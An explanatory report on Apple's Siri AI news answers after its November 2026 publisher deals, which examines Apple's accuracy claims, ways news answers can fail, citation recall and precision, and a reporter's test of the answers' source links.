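# Source links and accuracy claims in Siri AI's news answers

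## Siri AI and the publisher deals of November 2026

Siri AI is a rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, computers and watches. It still sets timers and sends messages, but it also holds conversations and writes answers to general questions, including ones about the news. On November 30, 2026, Apple announced commercial partnerships with news publishers, whose reporting Siri AI will use in those answers. Apple said the partnerships help Siri AI give accurate, current information and that its answers link to their sources. Outsiders can check both claims, but must do so separately because a wrong answer can still link correctly to its source. In early December 2026, the partnerships were only days old, and most of the public information about them came from Apple itself.

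### What Siri AI is and who can use it

Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, during its annual developer conference. The assistant can search a user's own messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and take actions inside apps. It can also fetch information from the web and write an answer from it, an ability Apple calls "broad world knowledge" and the one it uses for news questions. Apple's examples in June were easy questions, about the time and place of the next solar eclipse or the date of a musician's local concert. Questions about breaking news are harder because the facts change within hours and early reports often conflict.

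Siri AI is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its set of AI features. Apple Intelligence also includes notification summaries, which use AI to condense the alerts on a user's screen. These summaries, not Siri, produced the false news alerts of 2024 and 2025.

Developers could test Siri AI from the day it was announced. Apple released it to the public with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, going by the dated headlines in its *Newsroom*. More languages followed on October 26. By the end of November, Siri AI worked in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, and Apple still called it a beta. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains how to opt in, through an option labelled "Try Siri AI (Beta)", and how to return to the older assistant, now called "Siri Classic". Both assistants are therefore in use, and a complaint about what "Siri" told someone may concern either. On the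 iPhone, Siri AI requires a 15 Pro or later, and Apple limits each person's daily use.

Readers in the European Union can ask Siri AI about the news on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset, but not on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that obliges the largest technology platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. In Apple's account of the dispute, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), regulators would make the company give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps. Apple proposed an intermediary layer, the Trusted System Agent, to be phased in over 18 months, but says the European Commission refused. Apple also did not release Siri AI in China at the June launch, citing regulatory requirements there, and does not offer it to children under 13.

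### The models behind it

A large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of writing to produce text, generates the text of each answer. Siri AI's models resulted from a deal between Apple and Google. In a joint statement of January 12, 2026, published by Google (2026), the companies announced that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". They did not disclose terms, though Bloomberg had earlier reported a planned price of about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026).

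In June Apple described the result as a family of five models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two are small enough to run on the user's device. The other three run on servers. One of these makes images, and the other two, AFM 3 Cloud and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handle text. AFM 3 Cloud is the "workhorse", while AFM 3 Cloud Pro is used for complex reasoning and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

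Sources differ on how accurate it is to say that Siri runs on Gemini. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* describes the assistant as based on Gemini, which matches the joint statement. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* more carefully describes the cloud models as Apple's own, trained on proprietary data and then refined with data from Google's most advanced models. An error rate measured for Google's own Gemini assistant does not apply to Siri AI, because the two use different search systems.

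Siri AI's requests do not all go to the same model. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said in June that the company aims to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Two news questions could therefore go to models of different strength, and Apple's description of the model family does not link web answers to any one model. In tests Apple published, its graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's text to that of the company's 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of prompts, and the older model's on 8.7 percent. These results are good evidence of progress over the older model, but they do not include an error rate for questions about the news.

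### How an assistant of this kind answers a news question

A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, so if a user asks about yesterday's election, the model alone has only older material to draw on. Developers address this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it writes an answer.

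1. The system interprets the question and decides whether the answer needs fresh information. "Did they cut rates?", asked in the middle of a conversation about the Bank of England, has to become a usable search query, with the bank's name and a date in it.
2. A search engine compares the query with an index, a store of web pages that a crawler (software that visits and copies pages) collected earlier. It ranks the matches and returns the best few, often as excerpts and not whole articles.
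3. The model receives the question and the retrieved text together and composes an answer. It writes new sentences, so it can merge two articles, drop a qualification, or fill a gap with something from its training.
4. The software attaches links. In some designs the model marks a source as it writes each sentence. In others a separate program adds the links afterwards, or simply lists pages that the search returned.

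A mistake at an early step carries over into later ones. If the search returns last month's article about interest rates, the model can summarise it accurately and still give the user the wrong rate.

### What Apple has documented

In its privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, dated September 14, 2026, Apple says that some requests need up-to-date information and that the system can then use Search, Apple's own search service, to search the web. One of its examples is a question to Siri about current events. In *Search & Privacy*, dated October 26, Apple adds that Siri may send Search the user's request "or a subset of it". This suggests that some part of the system trims the question before searching, but Apple does not describe how.

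Retrieval is better documented. On the support page for its crawler, Applebot, Apple writes that the pages Applebot collects may give AI models additional context and current content while they generate an answer. Apple's example is again a world-knowledge question to Siri. PPC Land's *Apple rewrites Applebot rules to feed Siri AI* (2026) dates this wording to June 8, the day Apple announced Siri AI, and identifies the design as retrieval-augmented generation.

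Apple also lists what may influence the ranking of search results:

- how users in the aggregate have engaged with the results
- how well a page matches the search terms
- the number and quality of links to the page from elsewhere
- the user's approximate location
- the design of the page

Apple's list of web search ranking factors does not include their weights. Accuracy is not on the list, and a publisher's reputation could count only indirectly, for instance through the quality of the sites that link to it. The list covers web search in general, though, and Apple may well apply further rules when it picks material for a news answer.

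Website owners can keep their pages out of the answers. If a publisher adds a "nosnippet" tag to a page or marks it as paywalled, Apple promises not to give that page's content to its models as context, though the page can still appear in ordinary search results. A separate setting, Applebot-Extended, controls whether Apple may train its models on a site's content. Training shapes a model months before a user asks a question, while retrieval supplies a page when the user asks.

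Apple's wording about links has become firmer. Apple states on its Applebot page that answers "may include links" to sources that helped to generate them. Search Engine Journal complained that Apple did not explain when links appear, how often, or how anyone would measure them. In its November announcement, Apple dropped the "may" and said that responses "include links to the sources referenced to generate the answer", but did not specify whether a link belongs to a particular sentence or to the whole answer.

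Apple has documented that Siri AI searches the web, that its models can receive crawled pages as context, and that links accompany the answer. The rest is guesswork based on how similar products work, including how many pages the model receives, whether it gets whole articles or excerpts, and when the software chooses the links. Some older reporting fits the general picture. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence & Siri Revamp In 2026* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple was building a tool called World Knowledge Answers to look up and summarise information from across the internet. TheNote's *LLM Siri With 'World Knowledge' Search Feature Coming in Early 2026* lists the planned parts as a planner, a search system and a summarizer, which correspond to the first three steps. But both articles described a product still in development, and Apple had time to change the design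 before September 2026.

### The announcement of November 30

In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that Apple was offering publishers multiyear agreements to use their content in Siri AI. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* and 9to5Mac's *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access* repeated the Journal's report. The Journal did not identify the publishers, according to Engadget's *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI*.

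In November Apple named 21 of them. Grouped by home country, these partner publishers (news organisations with a commercial agreement that lets Siri AI use their reporting) are:

| Country | Partner publishers that Apple named |
|---|---|
| United States | Associated Press, The Atlantic, Axios, CNN, Condé Nast, Hearst, Los Angeles Times, Newsmax, People Inc., Sports Illustrated, USA TODAY Co., The Washington Post |
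| United Kingdom | BBC, The Guardian, Telegraph |
| Canada | The Globe and Mail, Postmedia, Toronto Star |
| Australia | Australian Broadcasting Corporation |
| New Zealand | RNZ |
| South Korea | The Chosun Daily |

The Associated Press is a news agency, which supplies stories to other outlets as well as publishing them itself. The BBC, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and RNZ are public broadcasters, while Condé Nast and People Inc. are best known for magazines. Apple named some of USA TODAY Co.'s titles, including USA TODAY itself and local papers such as The Arizona Republic, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean. It named none for Condé Nast or Hearst, so outsiders cannot tell which of their publications take part. The list ends with "and many more", so the absence of a well-known publisher such as The New York Times does not prove that it has no deal.

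The partners supply "past and real-time reporting", so Siri AI can draw on a publisher's archive as well as today's stories. The archive would help with a question such as how a long court case began. Apple does not specify how far back the archives go or how soon after publication a new story becomes available. It presents the partnerships as an expansion of what Siri AI already does with the web, and does not promise that news answers will use only partner publishers. An answer about current events may use partner reporting, other pages that Applebot has crawled, or both.

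Apple has not explained how the partners' stories reach the model. The route matters because several partners, including The Atlantic and The Washington Post, sell subscriptions, and under the Applebot rules Apple would not use an article as context if its publisher had marked the page as paywalled. A commercial agreement could give Siri AI access to such articles, perhaps through a direct feed, but nothing in the announcement confirms this. Telecompaper's *Apple signs up news publishers to support Siri AI responses* noted that Apple did not disclose any financial details, although two people familiar with the deals told The Information that payment depends on use.

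Apple plans to sign more "global and regional publishers" as Siri AI reaches more countries, so that answers can include locally relevant news. Siri AI works in French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, but Apple's published list names no publisher based in France, Japan, Portugal, Spain or Latin America. For now, an answer to a question in Japanese about a local election in Osaka may use little or nothing from the new partnerships.

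## What Apple's accuracy claim says

Apple makes its accuracy claim in two sentences of the November 30 announcement. In the opening paragraph, it says the collaboration "expands the ability of Siri AI" to give users "accurate, up-to-date information from the web". After listing the partners, it adds that access to these news sources helps deliver responses that are "even more timely and accurate". The first sentence describes an ability and the second makes a comparison, so neither guarantees that any particular answer is correct.

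Siri AI can have the ability to give accurate information and still fail to do so on a given question. "Expands" could also mean only that Siri AI covers more topics. If it can now answer questions about Indianapolis city politics because The Indianapolis Star takes part, its ability has expanded, even if it gets as many questions wrong as before.

The phrase "even more timely and accurate" most naturally compares the new answers with those of Siri AI without the partnerships, which could already search the web. Apple's product page offers "detailed, up-to-date insights" from online information and doesn't mention publishers. The claim could be true at any level of accuracy. If Siri AI answered 30 of 100 news questions wrongly before the deals and 25 afterwards (these numbers are invented), its answers would be more accurate, but a quarter of them would still be wrong. More timely answers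 can also be less accurate, since the first reports of an earthquake are more likely to contain mistakes than the next day's.

Apple could test the comparison by asking the same model the same questions on the same day, with and without the partners' articles. Outsiders cannot exclude those articles. They could compare answers from October with answers from December, but the news changed in between, as did the software, from iOS 27 to iOS 27.2.

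Apple wrote only that the deals help, but some of the press coverage made the accuracy claim firmer. Welch (2026), in *Apple Partners With CNN, Associated Press on Siri AI Push*, wrote that the partnerships "will result in" more accurate and current responses. The summary of AppleInsider's *Siri AI will answer news queries after Apple strikes deal* (2026) said the deals were meant "to make sure" that Siri AI provides accurate news.

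### Four ways a news answer can fail

Apple does not define "accurate", and a news answer can go wrong in more than one way. In an invented example, a ferry hits a pier at dawn, and at 9 a.m. a newspaper correctly reports that four people have died. Three of the injured later die in hospital, and at 4 p.m. the newspaper publishes a second article that gives the new total of seven deaths, four at the pier and three in hospital. At 5 p.m. a user asks Siri AI how many people the accident killed.

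| Failure | Answer at 5 p.m. | Linked page | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Eleven people died." | Another site, which reported eleven by mistake | Seven people died |
| Unsupported statement | "Seven people died." | The 9 a.m. article | The article gives the number as four |
| Outdated statement | "Four people have died." | The 9 a.m. article | The number was right at 9 a.m. but not at 5 p.m. |
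| Misleading omission | "Three people died in hospital." | The 4 p.m. article | The answer leaves out the four deaths at the pier |

The answer "eleven" is false because it conflicts with the facts, even though the other site made the mistake and Siri AI repeated it. The answer still has what researchers call faithfulness, which means that it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is right.

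A statement is unsupported if it does not appear in the answer's source. It can still be true, as "seven" is here. The model may have read both articles and the software attached the wrong link, or the model may have produced the right number by chance. A user who opens the link finds a different number on the page and cannot tell which of these happened.

An outdated statement was true when the source published it. "Four people have died" is also false by 5 p.m., but it belongs in a separate category because the error comes from the search rather than the writing. Perhaps Apple's index did not yet contain the newer article. Including the time would have helped, because "four people had died as of 9 a.m." is still true in the afternoon, though less useful than the current number.

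A misleading omission is a true statement that leaves the reader with a false belief because something is missing. The user asked for a total and will probably think three is the total. Omissions are difficult to measure because a fact-checker checking each word of the answer finds nothing wrong. Every short answer also leaves something out, and not every missing detail matters. The deaths at the pier matter here, while the ferry's name would not. In a political story, two careful judges could easily disagree about which details matter.

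The word "accurate" in Apple's claim plainly rules out false statements, and "up-to-date" rules out outdated ones. Many readers would also expect an accurate answer to match its source and include everything important, but Apple did not say so explicitly.

### What Apple has published about accuracy

As of early December 2026, Apple had not published an error rate for Siri AI's news answers, or a baseline error rate for answers produced without the partners' reporting. It also had not described a test method, such as which questions it asked and who judged the replies, or a procedure for correcting wrong news answers. Apple may well have run such tests internally without publishing the results.

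Apple's published comparisons with its older models do not show how accurate Siri AI's news answers are, although Apple's reviewers did rate truthfulness, among other qualities, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple foundation models explained*. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Apple had not yet published benchmark results (scores on standard tests) and planned to release some later in the year. Those results would help show how accurate the news answers are only if the tests included recent events and gave the model the same search results that Siri AI uses.

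A leaked document gives some idea of how Apple's reviewers judge truthfulness. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes 170 pages of confidential instructions for people who score an assistant's replies. Search Engine Land could not tell whether Apple wrote them for Apple Intelligence, Siri or both, and Apple had not responded to its request for comment when the article appeared. The instructions divide truthfulness into two parts:

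- Factual correctness, which requires that reviewers can verify the information and that it is accurate in the real world.
- Contextual correctness, which applies when the user supplies reference material, such as a passage to summarise. The reply must then rest only on that material, and reviewers mark it "not truthful" if it adds anything from outside, even a correct fact.

These rules correspond closely to false statements and unsupported statements, but not exactly, because the contextual rule covers material from the user, while a news answer relies on pages the system found. According to Search Engine Land, reviewers consider missing information under a separate rating, "satisfaction". Its account does not mention a rule for outdated information.

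The reviewers rate each reply "truthful", "partially truthful" or "not truthful". A reply is partially truthful if its main answer is right but a supporting detail is wrong. In the ferry example, an answer with the correct death toll but the wrong port would be partially truthful. If Apple ever publishes an error rate, readers will need to know how it counted partially truthful replies, because that could change the rate a great deal.

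### The Associated Press's argument

The Associated Press, one of the partners, gave a reason to expect accurate answers. In *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026), its chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, said that technology companies rely on the agency "because accurate answers start with factual, nonpartisan and independent reporting". This is plausible, because an assistant that retrieves a mistaken article will often repeat the mistake, as with the eleven deaths in the ferry example, and a careful news agency makes fewer such mistakes. But accurate reporting doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. The agency could report all seven deaths correctly and promptly, and Siri AI could still retrieve the morning article and answer "four". Heitmann did not claim that the agency had tested Siri AI's answers.

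The Associated Press also has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells news to technology companies, it made the statement to announce an agreement with Apple, and Heitmann used the same statement to call for "fair compensation" from the industry. The sums may be large, since the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had discussed a nine-figure budget for publishers, according to MacRumors. If the agency's contract ties payment to use, which neither party has confirmed, the agency will earn more when Siri AI uses its stories more often. Heitmann may still be right, but the statement contains no measurements.

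### What Apple tells users to check

Apple is more cautious when it addresses Siri AI users. Its support page about reporting problems says that the quality of Siri AI's output "may vary" and that users "should always check for appropriateness and accuracy." Apple gave the same advice in an earlier version of the page, which covered Apple Intelligence as a whole, so the warning is general and does not point to any known problem with news.

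The November announcement refers users to the Apple Intelligence terms, which cover Siri AI by name. These terms deal with usage limits, age restrictions and availability, and do not mention accuracy. They supplement the software licence for each device. In the *visionOS Software License Agreement*, the licence for the Vision Pro headset, Apple states that neither it nor its content providers guarantee the "accuracy, completeness, reliability, or timeliness" of data that its software displays. Apple advertised accuracy and timeliness in November. This version of the licence predates Siri AI, so the current wording may differ.

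In the same licence, Apple tells users to evaluate AI output for accuracy before using or sharing it, "including using human review as appropriate". Apple also disclaims responsibility for examining the accuracy or timeliness of other companies' material, and describes links to outside websites as a convenience. Lawyers write clauses like these to limit a company's liability, and would probably write them for a very reliable product too. The clauses are therefore poor evidence of how often Siri AI is wrong, but they leave users responsible for checking its answers.

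Many users may never read any of this. The *iPhone User Guide* page that explains how to turn on and activate Siri has no warning about accuracy. None of these documents mentions a notice beside the answer, where someone reading about the ferry would be most likely to see it.

### Reporting a wrong answer

Users can report a bad answer through Report a Concern, Apple's built-in feedback tool. Apple explains on the tool's support page that users may need to tap and hold a Siri AI response to reveal the button. On a Mac, they move the pointer over the response to reveal a "More" button. They then pick a category for the problem and can add details. With the report, Apple collects the device model, the language, and the versions of the operating system and the AI model. The model version could help engineers find the cause, since different models may handle different requests.

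Apple says that it will evaluate the feedback and may use it to improve its products, for example by training models. *Report a Concern & Privacy*, an Apple notice dated December 12, 2025, adds that the company uses the information to help solve the reported problem. Apple does not promise to reply, to correct the answer, or to alert other people who received the same false information. A newspaper can attach a correction to an article for everyone who opens it later, but Siri AI writes a separate reply for each person who asks, so there is no single article to correct. Training is also slow compared with the news. If the user in the ferry example reports the outdated number at 5 p.m., the report may improve a later model, but it will not help someone who asks the same question at 6 p.m. unless Apple has a faster process that it has not described.

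According to the December 2025 notice, users can let Apple send OpenAI their reports of problems with ChatGPT, which they can reach through an extension, and send Google their reports of problems with image searches. Apple lists no option to send a report to a news publisher whose article an answer has misrepresented. However, the notice is older than the publisher deals, and Apple may have agreed on a private channel with its partners.

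Report a Concern works only while the response is on the user's screen. If Siri AI falsely tells a stranger that the ferry's captain was drunk, the captain cannot report that answer from another phone without first getting Siri AI to repeat it. Apple says its support staff cannot see the question, the response or the feedback. Apple has a separate privacy form for people who object to its training models on web pages that contain their personal data. The form requires the addresses of the pages, and Apple may decline the request. It would not help the captain if the pages were accurate and Siri AI had added the false claim.

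## What a source link shows

Apple writes in its November 30 announcement that when users ask Siri AI for information, "responses include links to the sources ...". If this is true, the linked pages played some part in producing the answer, but they need not contain the information in it. A model could take the name of a port from an article about a ferry accident and the death toll from somewhere else, and the article would still be a source it had "referenced". Apple adds that the links let users "explore topics in more depth" on the publisher's own platform, but does not mention using them to check the answer.

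The sentence also leaves open whether the links cover every page the model read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) studied about 14,000 conversations with assistants that search the web, and found that Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question but cited only three or four. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Siri AI, because they see the links but not the pages the model received. Apple may have a fuller record, because it would need to log whose articles Siri AI used if payment depends on use, as The Information reported. Apple has not disclosed whether the links come from such a log.

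### How Siri AI displays its links

Beta testers saw source links in Siri AI in June 2026, months before the publisher deals. Lara (2026), in *How Siri AI Could Change Search*, tried eight searches and found the links in a "Sources" panel that came with the written answer. Lara manages search optimisation for the retailer Staples and asked about office products, so the test shows how the links looked in June but not how well they worked for news.

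The panel seems to apply to the whole answer. Lara does not mention any markers that tie a link to a particular sentence. For a question about office chairs for tall people, the panel listed a dozen review sites, including Forbes. A reader with only the panel to go on might have to open all twelve pages to check one fact about one chair. Lara also does not say whether each entry showed the publisher's name, a headline or only a web address. Apple's announcement and its crawler page do not settle these points either, and Apple may have changed the design between June and December.

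Some replies had no web sources. When Lara searched for "Staples office chairs" and for office supplies nearby, Siri AI returned a map card for the nearest shop. The sources could also change within a conversation. When Lara added a height and a budget after the first answer about chairs, Siri AI recommended different chairs and cited different pages. If someone asks several questions about a news story, the links under the latest reply may therefore not cover the earlier replies.

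Every answer Lara received from the June version ended with a warning that the assistant may make mistakes and that users should verify important details.

Links are less useful when Siri AI speaks. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, Siri answers aloud when someone activates it by voice. When someone presses a button instead, Siri answers aloud unless the phone is in Silent mode. Users can change this, and Siri AI has its own settings for spoken and silent responses. A spoken answer can still come with text. In *Siri AI Hands On*, a reviewer asked aloud for a sunrise hike near the Golden Gate Bridge, got both a spoken and a written answer, and swiped down on the written one for more details.

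But someone who asks through headphones, with the phone in a pocket, sees neither the text nor any links. Siri AI could name a publisher aloud, but neither of these guide pages mentions it doing so. According to Search Engine Journal, the Siri app saves conversations and syncs them across devices, so the listener might be able to check the links later if the app keeps them too.

### Attribution, source links and supporting citations

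People loosely use "citing a source" for three things that can occur separately. Attribution means telling the reader which organisation a piece of information comes from. "Seven people died, the BBC reports" is attribution even without a link. A source link appears with an answer and leads to a page presented as one of the answer's sources. A supporting citation is a source link whose page states the claim the link is attached to.

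An answer can name an organisation without citing it as a source. In Lara's test, Siri AI recommended chairs by Herman Miller and Steelcase, but its panel listed independent review sites rather than the makers' own pages. Similarly, an answer about job cuts at The Washington Post might be based entirely on an article in The Guardian.

A reader needs a supporting citation to check a claim. The ferry accident from the accuracy examples, in which seven people died, shows how an answer can include a link without providing such a citation.

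**A homepage.** Suppose Siri AI answers "Seven people died" and links to the newspaper's homepage. The attribution is correct, since the newspaper did report the number. The homepage may support the claim at 5 p.m., if its main headline includes the death toll, but by the next morning the editors have moved the story and the reader has to search for it. Scire (2026), in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, asked for news around Boston and got links to the homepages of The Boston Globe and two local television stations. GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) adds that even if the story is still there, the reader must work out which headline matches Siri AI's sentence. Apple's sentence could still be true of such a link, because a crawler can collect a homepage like any other page, and its headlines would be enough for a short list of the day's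 news.

Many publishers let other companies' sites carry their articles. If Siri AI links to a syndicated copy of the newspaper's article, the page includes the statement that seven people died, so it is a supporting citation. But if the label gives only the other site's name, it credits a company that did no reporting, and a reader who trusts the newspaper would not learn that the story came from it. Apple also promises that links lead to "the publisher's platform", and this one does not. One of the links Scire received led to a USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News. The copy may also still contain an error after the newspaper has corrected it on its own site.

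A linked article can change after Siri AI cites it. Suppose the newspaper rewrites its first article at 4 p.m. instead of publishing a second one, keeping the same address but replacing "four" with "seven". Someone who asked Siri AI at 10 a.m. was told "four", with a link to a page that supported that answer at the time. If that person opens the link in the evening, the page contradicts the answer.

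A different fault can look the same. Apple stores copies of the pages its crawler visits so it can fetch them less often. If Siri AI answered a question at 5 p.m. from a copy stored that morning, the live page already contradicted the answer when the user received it. To tell the two faults apart, a reader needs to know when Siri AI wrote the answer and when the newspaper changed the article. GeekRadar makes a similar point about news agency stories. An agency may revise a key figure during the day without changing the reporter's name at the top, so a reader needs the time stamp and any note about the update to work out what reporters knew and when.

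A source link can open a page that covers the subject but doesn't support the claim. For example, Siri AI might answer a question about a ferry accident with "Seven people died" and link to an article about the ferry company's safety record that mentions the accident but not the number of deaths. This is the hardest failure to notice, because the publisher is real, the headline is about the right ferry, and the link opens a proper article. Someone who only glances at the page will probably feel reassured. Finding the problem requires reading the whole article, since the number could have been in any paragraph.

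If Siri AI draws on a paywalled article, readers without a subscription see the answer and the publisher's name but not the passage that would confirm it. Apple has not announced whether users who follow a link from Siri AI can read such articles for free.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers use two measures to quantify these distinctions. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

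In the invented answer below, Siri AI makes five statements about the ferry and gives two links. Link A opens a short update about the casualties. Link B opens the newspaper's homepage, which now leads with another story.

| Statement in the answer | Does link A support it? | Does link B support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people died. | Yes | No |
| Three of them died in hospital. | Yes | No |
| The ferry was carrying 60 passengers. | No | No |
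| The ferry was built in 1998. | No | No |
| The service will resume on Friday. | No | No |

The links support two of the five statements, so recall is 40 percent. One of the two links supports at least one statement, so precision is 50 percent.

Either number can be misleading by itself. If Siri AI dropped the homepage link, precision would rise to 100 percent, but three of the five statements would still have no support. If it kept both links and added one to a shipping register that gives the year the ferry was built, recall would rise to 3/5 and precision to 2/3. Neither number measures whether a statement is true. The answer "Eleven people died" would score 100 percent on both if it linked to the site that mistakenly reported eleven deaths.

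The measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), a study of the first generation of AI search engines. The study put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat and had people judge whether the cited pages supported each sentence. On average, recall was 51.5 percent and precision 74.5 percent. These figures are too old to describe any current product, and the study did not test Siri AI. It also found that answers the judges rated more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, which may still be true. One likely reason is that answers copied closely from their sources are easy to verify but awkward to read.

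Liu and colleagues also counted a sentence as fully supported, and its citations as correct, when no single cited page supported the whole sentence but the pages together did. For example, an answer might give the total number of deaths and the number of people in hospital in one sentence, and cite one page for each.

Siri AI's panel would complicate a test of this kind, because the original method assumes that each citation follows a particular sentence. With a single panel for the whole answer, a tester has to count each page once and check whether it supports anything in the answer. If link A supports two statements and link B supports none, precision is 1/2. If link A instead appeared after both statements it supports, and link B after a third, the answer would contain three citations and precision would be 2/3. The panel score is therefore not directly comparable with one from an assistant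 that cites its sources sentence by sentence.

Later researchers have adapted the measures, and one version suits the panel fairly well. Wu, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, counted a statement as supported if any source given in the same response supported it. They also calculated the share of responses in which every statement had support, a much stricter test. About 30 percent of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. The questions were medical, so the percentages are a poor guide to news answers, but with any assistant a modest share of unsupported statements can affect a large share of answers, because each answer contains several statements.

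This way of counting gives the assistant full credit for a supporting page listed among a dozen others, although a reader might never find it. *DeepTRACE* (2025), by Narayanan Venkit, Laban, Zhou and colleagues, includes a measure called citation thoroughness that would expose this problem. The researchers record which listed sources support each statement, then calculate the share of those matches that the answer marks with a citation. If three listed pages give the ferry's death toll and the answer cites one of them beside the number, it has marked one match out of three. An answer that lists its sources in a panel but cites none of them in the text has marked no matches, even if every page in the panel is relevant.

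Wu et al. and *DeepTRACE* both used language models for much of the judging, which makes large tests practical. The judging model can make mistakes, so testers need to compare its judgments with those of human reviewers. For news, they would also have to save each linked page when the answer is given, because the article could change before anyone judges the citation and no longer support the claim.

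### How often readers open the links

A supporting citation corrects a mistake only for people who open it, and the best evidence from AI summaries in Google's search results suggests that few do. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, Chapekis and Lieb (2025) of the Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Users clicked a link in the AI summary in 1 percent of visits to results pages that had one, although 88 percent of the summaries cited three or more sources.

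Users were also less likely to click an ordinary search result when a summary appeared, doing so in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent without one. This does not prove that summaries caused the difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question, which may be ones that a sentence or two can answer. Google rejected the study, calling its method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. But the 1 percent figure does not depend on this comparison, and the true figure would have to be many times higher for most readers to be checking sources.

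People report clicking far more often than that. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed people in six countries for *Generative AI and News Report 2025*. About a third of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often click through to the sources. The two studies cover different people, and someone who "often" clicks may be thinking only of the answers that mattered to them. Pew's figure still deserves more weight as a measure of behaviour because it comes from recorded visits rather than memory.

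Neither study covers Siri AI, and its users might behave differently. Google's summaries appear above a list of ordinary results, so a reader who doubts a summary can click on one of those instead. The source links in a Siri AI answer may be the only way to the web, so people could use them more. They could use them less when the answer is spoken. Some people may also look more carefully at news about an election or a nearby accident than at the results of the everyday searches that make up much of Pew's data.

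Apple could measure how often users tap the links, but it has not published a figure. Publishers may not be able to work it out themselves. When Siri AI launched in June, Search Engine Journal found that Apple offered website owners no report of when their pages appeared in answers. Apple also had not explained whether visits from Siri AI would be identifiable as such, so a newspaper might not be able to distinguish readers who came to check an answer from those who typed in its address.

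## How Siri AI linked its news answers on November 30

On the day Apple announced the publisher deals, Scire, deputy editor of the journalism publication Nieman Lab, asked Siri AI for Monday's news, news from the weekend and news around Boston. Scire thought Siri AI "answered reasonably well" but did much worse at linking to the relevant articles. The three answers included seven links in total.

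The answers probably date from the first few hours after the announcement. CNA's *Apple taps news publishers to power responses from Siri AI* (2026) has a time stamp equivalent to 10:38 a.m. in New York, and Scire published the results at 2:36 p.m. One of the linked pages is a South African news update labelled 6 p.m., which is 11 a.m. in New York. Unless the site posted it early, Siri AI found that page less than four hours after it appeared. Siri AI's search can evidently find new pages quickly, as "up-to-date" answers require, but those pages also have to be relevant.

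### Monday's news

Siri AI named five subjects when Scire asked for the day's top news:

- the close of this year's hurricane season
- re:Invent, a conference that Amazon holds
- the collapse of negotiations over a unity government in Israel
- a statement from the White House about export controls affecting the chipmaker Nvidia
- reports that the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, will visit China

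Siri AI gave two links for the whole answer, one to a USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News and the other to a roundup from DailyAI, a site about artificial intelligence. Scire does not say which of the five subjects each page covered, but the web addresses give some idea. The Yahoo address describes live updates of Florida news, which could easily mention the end of the hurricane season. The DailyAI address mentions OpenAI and Indian copyright "plus 4 more", which could include Amazon's conference or the Nvidia statement.

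Even on that generous guess, the Israeli talks and Kim's trip have no obvious source. A Florida news page and an AI newsletter are unlikely to cover either. Several of Apple's partners would be natural sources for Kim's trip, including The Chosun Daily in Seoul and the Associated Press, but Siri AI linked to neither.

GeekRadar warns against judging this answer by the number of links alone, since one article can support several facts. Two links could be enough for five subjects if one led to a good summary of world news. But readers have to guess which link goes with which subject, and two of the five may have no supporting link.

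The Florida page is a live page that editors add to throughout the day, so a reader who opens it in the evening may have to scroll past many newer entries to find the one Siri AI used.

### The weekend's news

The weekend answer had the worst links. Siri AI gave no links for its three top stories: the seizure of United Fidelity Bank, Iranian threats to data centers in the United States, and a political shift to the right in Spain. One of its two links went to The Profiler, a South African news site, for an item about South Africa taking over the presidency of a United Nations conference. The other went to a press release about a monthly index of supply chain activity, which Scire called "a fairly niche item".

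Scire does not say whether Siri AI's answer mentioned the conference and the index below the three main stories. If it did, both links may have been correct citations for those minor items. If it did not, the links had no visible connection to the answer. Either way, the answer gave no source links for the main stories, including the bank seizure.

Both pages are also dated Monday, although the question was about the weekend. Linking to The Profiler is still reasonable, because a Monday roundup can report what happened on Sunday. The press release is harder to defend, because the company published its new index figure on Monday, after the weekend was over.

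This answer is also the best available test of Apple's statement about source links. If the bank seizure was as recent as the answer implied, Siri AI must have taken the news from a page that its search returned. That page may have been The Profiler's roundup, which may have covered stories other than the one Scire mentions. Otherwise, Siri AI used at least one page that it did not link to.

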